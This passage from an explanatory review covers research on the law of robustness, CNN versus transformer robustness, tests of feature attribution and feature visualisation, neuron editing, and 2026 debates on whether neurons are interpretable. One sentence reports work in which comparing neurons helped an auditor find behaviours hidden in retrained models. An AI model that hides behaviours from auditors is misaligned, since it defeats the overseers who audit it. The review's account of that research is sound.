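- n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in each input (such as pixels), and p is the number of parameters.
- ε is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below the noise level σ², the part of the labels' variation that the inputs cannot explain. It is unrelated to the ε that limits an attacker.
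- The sign ≳ means "at least", ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The original version also divides ε by σ.

With n = 1,000 examples of d = 100 values each, a model needs about p = 1,000 parameters to fit the data, one per example. At that size √(nd/p) = √100 = 10, so the model must be quite jagged. Reducing the factor to 1 takes p = nd = 100,000 parameters.

The proof starts from isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a function with Lipschitz constant L is chosen before seeing the data. To fit the data, the function must output +1 on about half the examples and −1 on the others. Since it is nearly constant, at least one of those outputs occurs on a random input with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance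 of fitting all n examples is then at most about e^(−nd/L²).

Rounding each of the p parameters to a fine grid leaves roughly e^p functions for training to choose from. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Rearranging this condition gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

The law assumes that the inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. It also assumes that the labels are noisy, that the parameters are not enormous, and that small changes to them change the model only slightly. It applies only to models that fit the data more closely than the noise level, so a developer can avoid it by stopping training earlier.

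Under these assumptions, the law implies that a smooth model must be large, but not that training a large model will produce a smooth one. Even a smooth model that fits the data may be useless. To show that about nd parameters can be enough, Bubeck and Sellke built a function with a small bump at each training example, as high as that example's label. It fits the training data perfectly but outputs zero on nearly all new inputs.

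They also estimated that a robust model for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called this estimate highly speculative. Researchers were then training networks with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters for robustness on ImageNet. The estimate depends heavily on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption and obtained the weaker bound ε√(n/p), which leaves open the possibility that about one parameter per example is enough. They also proved that Lip(f) must be at least of order εn^(1/d) however many parameters the model has, so with enough data no model can fit below the noise level and remain smooth.

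Later work has extended the law to more realistic data. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, kept the √(nd/p) rate while relaxing one assumption at a time:

- The inputs can vary more widely than isoperimetry allows, but only if the model is not too large for the number of examples.
- In a mixture of populations, the bound can depend on the average population instead of the worst one.
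- The model can have several outputs, although in some cases the bound gets weaker as their number grows.
- Examples can depend on earlier ones, as in a series of measurements over time.

The law concerns training data, while users care about attacks on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, worked out part of it. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most ρ. If a model with Lipschitz constant L fits the data to ε below the noise level, its error under attack is higher on new data than on training data by at least

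σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².

For instance, the difference is at least 0.25 − 0.45² ≈ 0.05 when σ² = 0.25, ε = 0.09 and Lρ = 0.05. A smooth model that has fitted the noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is.

### Does the type of network matter?

For years, most image recognition relied on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up a picture from small neighbouring regions. Transformers instead use self-attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part. By 2021 several studies had concluded that transformers were more robust. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in the main-conference paper *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these studies had compared unequal models, such as a CNN with 25 million parameters and a transformer with 86 million.

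They chose a better-matched pair of models: ResNet-50, a CNN with about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million. After the same number of passes through the training data, the two reached 76.9% and 76.8% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The transformer resisted adversarial examples better than the CNN only until the researchers changed the CNN's design or training. They trained both models on attacked images and let an attacker change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255. The transformer classified 35.5% of the images correctly and the CNN 26.4%. The CNN also reached 35.5% when they gave it the transformer's activation function, a simple formula applied inside the network. Training on attacked images lowered both models' accuracy on ordinary photographs to about 67%. On attacks that paste small patches onto an image, the transformer scored 47.7%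 and the CNN 19.7%, but the CNN scored 52.4% after receiving training similar to the transformer's on altered and combined images.

On unusual images that nobody had designed as an attack, the transformer kept its lead.

| Test | CNN, usual training | CNN, best training found | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult real photographs, accuracy | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Corrupted photographs, error score (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
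| Images with altered texture, accuracy | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues tried to transfer this robustness to the CNN by training it to imitate the transformer's outputs, but the CNN remained much less robust. They concluded that self-attention was the key. Their evidence pointed to the transformer's design, but that design differs from a CNN's in many ways besides self-attention.

Two of the same researchers, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, helped overturn that conclusion a year later in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). The team borrowed three features from transformers but left out self-attention. They cut each image into patches at the start, let each processing step cover a wider area, and removed some of the layers that rescale or transform signals. The resulting CNN beat DeiT-S on all four robustness tests, scoring 18.6% against 16.2%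 on images with altered texture. Patches alone raised one CNN's score on that test from 10.6% to 17.0%, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 79.7% to 78.5%.

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared newer CNNs and transformers, each trained with its own best method, and found that neither type was clearly more robust. In another test, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. Accuracy stayed above 95% when the researchers randomised the photographs at test time, but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when they randomised the digits. Both types had learned the simpler digits and largely ignored the photographs, so a transformer's self-attention does not stop it from relying on a spurious correlation.

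### Training on a model's own mistakes

Another way to make a model more reliable is to collect its mistakes, add them to the training data and repeat. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, researchers at Meta AI who studied this method in 2021 found "sharply diminishing returns". Examples chosen to expose mistakes taught a model more than random ones, but collecting ever more of them looked like an impractical way to reach human-level reliability.

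## Do explanations help people find a model's faults?

Two of the workshops dealt with explanations. XAI4Debugging covered explanations for developers, who already know a lot about their model and need to find and repair its errors. According to NeurIPS's *eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis*, developers mostly worked by trial and error, guided by overall scores from which they could learn little about a model's skills. XAI4Debugging (2021) lists 20 accepted papers. Human-Centered AI, held the day before, covered explanations for people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. Its organisers wanted to know which kinds of explanation help which people. NeurIPS's *Human Centered AI* (2021) lists 40 papers, on subjects such as symptom checkers, Netflix and small loans.

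### How feature attribution works

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a bird as a tern. The simplest form of feature attribution explains that answer in three steps:

1. The network turns the pixel values x₁, x₂, … into a score for each species. "Tern" gets the highest score, S.
2. For every pixel, the method calculates the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is how fast S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
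3. It ignores the signs and draws the results as an image, with the most influential pixels brightest. This image is called a saliency map.

If S were 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0x₃, the three pixels would score 3, 2 and 0. In a real network, the gradients are different for every photograph. A developer who sees a bright patch on the bird's beak is reassured, while one on a watermark in the corner suggests a spurious correlation.

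There are many ways to map which parts of an image affect a model's output. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner maps. LIME hides parts of the image and records how the output changes. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes on average across different combinations of features. These methods can produce quite different maps, and for an ordinary photograph nobody knows which map is right.

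### Tests with a known answer

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, got around this by altering the data. They randomly relabelled photographs of easily confused bird species into two new classes, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the images in one class, such as by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colours. A model that still classifies nearly every test image correctly must be relying on the altered area, so nearly all of the attribution should fall there.

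The team trained 100 models, and 70% of them reached more than 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of the attribution in the right place. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have put 40%. SHAP also worked better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, though developers most need help with the faint ones. Most methods were poor at showing that a model had relied on the absence of a watermark.

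Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their model learned this pattern and was right more than 97% of the time. The model used attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight, and many researchers had read such weights as explanations. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

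The image test is strict, since a map with 69% of its attribution on a watermark might still make a developer suspicious. But the developer could not know how far to trust a map of a real model. Zhou and colleagues recommended first testing any explanation method on a model built to rely on a known feature.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

Julius Adebayo's invited talk at XAI4Debugging was about a harder case, in which the developer doesn't know what the spurious signal might be. The experiments appeared in full the next year in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers deliberately built faulty models using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each faulty model's training data, one class carried a spurious signal: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They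 counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images it had put in other classes made it reassign more than 85% of them to the class that carried the signal in training.

Besides feature attribution, the team tested concept activation, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output, and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes and tested for them, the explanations could usually reveal the problem, but the blur was much harder to detect. When the researchers looked only at images without the signal, as an unsuspecting developer might, none of the methods reliably showed that anything was wrong. Concept activation is limited here because a developer who has never thought of hospital tags will not test for them.

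Attribution maps also produced false alarms. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs with a tag, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 on the faulty model and 0.76 on a normal model that ignored the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

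Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
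|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Even without the warning, SmoothGrad and concept activation lowered the faulty model's rating by a point, to 3, and did not change the normal model's rating. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer may still release the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued more optimistically that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations, and it proposed a way to compare types of explanation on that task.

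*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had already gone further and questioned whether some saliency maps depend on the model at all. It proposed replacing a trained network with an untrained one with random weights. If the map stays much the same, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Guided backpropagation failed this check, while the plain gradient passed.

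At XAI4Debugging, Gal Yona presented a reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the check had depended on the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, and the trained network's map may still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed the other redesigned checks.

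Yona and Greenfeld's main evidence was a set of example maps that they judged by eye. These maps show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned, but not that a developer can rely on it. In the later experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, guided backpropagation was the best attribution method at highlighting a known tag, but also the most prone to false alarms. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the sanity check may be so easy to pass that it doesn't separate good methods from bad ones.

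### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature attribution explains one decision at a time, while feature visualisation is meant to show what a single unit in a network responds to in general. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. The resulting synthetic images were popular because they seemed to isolate the cause of the response. In natural photographs, a dog's eye nearly always comes with a dog's face, so it is hard to tell which one the unit is responding to.

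At the main conference, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict a unit's behaviour. Each participant saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a new photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more strongly. The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the paper's two first authors also took part as experts.

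Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and those who saw synthetic images 67%. People who saw natural photographs did about as well, at 66% to 67%, and so did those who saw either a mixture of natural and synthetic images or photographs blurred everywhere except in one important area. The experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the recruits, so lack of effort or skill doesn't explain the low scores. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63%.

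The patch had a fixed size and often could not cover exactly the part of the image that mattered, which may have kept all the scores down. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested only some units of one network, InceptionV1. Still, if synthetic images isolated causes much better than photographs do, this task should have shown some advantage.

### Changing a model from the inside

A more direct way to learn what a part of a network does is to change it and see what happens. Antverg and Belinkov did this in *Are All Neurons Created Equal?* with a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that represents each word at each layer by 768 numbers, one per neuron. Researchers often study such numbers with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as the word's tense from them. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about tense, but the model may not be using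 it.

To change a word from present to past tense, Antverg and Belinkov calculated each neuron's average value for present-tense words and for past-tense words. They then shifted the most relevant neurons by a multiple of the difference:

new value = old value + α × (past average − present average),

with a larger α for neurons they ranked as more important. This could turn "think" into "thought". When they used the method on grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 50 neurons in an early layer changed the model's output for 49% of the words. In 37% of cases it changed only the gender, as intended, and in the other 12% it did some other damage. Setting the same number of neurons to zero changed just 1% of the words.

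They also compared three ways of ranking neurons by importance. The ranking that usually did worst in tests with probes was the best at picking neurons that changed the output. A developer who uses a probe to locate gender bias, for example, could therefore edit the wrong neurons.

Jacob Andreas's talk was about describing neurons in words. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents the method, called MILAN. It collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most, marks the areas that caused the response, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

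log p(d | images) − λ log p(d).

The first term favours descriptions that a person would probably give of those areas. The second penalises descriptions that people would give of almost anything, such as "objects", and λ sets the size of the penalty. MILAN learned both probabilities from 60,000 descriptions written by people.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct label written in the corner. When they wrote random labels on the test photographs, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on photographs without misleading text. They used MILAN to find 300 neurons that responded to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers did not use the misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete. MILAN also made mistakes, such as describing brass instruments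 as noodle dishes. A list of descriptions could reveal a fault that nobody expected, but in this experiment the researchers already knew to search for text.

### Single neurons in 2026

Researchers later became less interested in single neurons, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to break a network's activity down into simpler features.

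In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. Cammarata blamed the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In language models, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues followed in November with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), which found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

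Work at Anthropic in the same month supported part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the Gospels and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

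Antverg and Belinkov's point that a neuron's effect matters more than the information it contains now has much broader support. Zimmermann and colleagues ran their experiment on InceptionV1, so some of their participants' difficulty may have come from that network's design. The newer work also does more to find unexpected faults. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in the retrained models. This comparison would not reveal a fault that the original model already had.

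Other researchers think Cammarata's conclusion goes too far. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or part of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is easy to describe, a person would still have to read a huge number of them to follow one prediction of a large model.

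Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Its newer priorities include tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour that people have already seen, such as attacks on real computer systems (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This work is closer to debugging as it was understood at the 2021 workshop.

### Should users get explanations at all?

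A developer can check an explanation by changing the model, but a patient or loan applicant usually can't. Several contributors to Human-Centered AI disagreed about what such people should get instead.

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech warned of "explainability pitfalls", in which an explanation unintentionally misleads people. They distinguished these from dark patterns, which are designed to trick users. Their evidence was a case study in which people placed unwarranted trust in numerical explanations. One case shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found are a related danger, since nobody designed those maps to deceive either.

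Claudio Pinhanez of IBM Research went further in a position paper, *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations*. He argued that systems should make users aware of the systems' limitations, and that explanations could get in the way. The paper doesn't report an experiment comparing the two approaches. Showing uncertainty also has risks. When Band and colleagues tested eye-disease models on patients from another country, the standard network's uncertainty estimates became a poor guide to which diagnoses a doctor should check.

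Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, a keynote speaker at the workshop, has long argued for instead using models simple enough for people to follow. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin wrote that an explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. The best-known evidence comes from criminal justice, where a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses far more information. A defendant can check such rules for mistakes, which is not possible with a secret formula.

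That evidence is strongest for data in tables, where each column already means something to a person. Short rules about pixels or words are harder to write, and a model designed to be interpretable can still mislead people. Zhou and colleagues tested text classifiers that first select a few words and then base their prediction on those words alone. In one version of the beer reviews, the articles (words such as "the") in one half of each review predicted the label, and those in the other half did not. The classifiers were more than 97% accurate, but they often selected articles from the half that did not predict the label. A reader who saw every word the classifier had received could therefore still be wrong about which ones determined its prediction.
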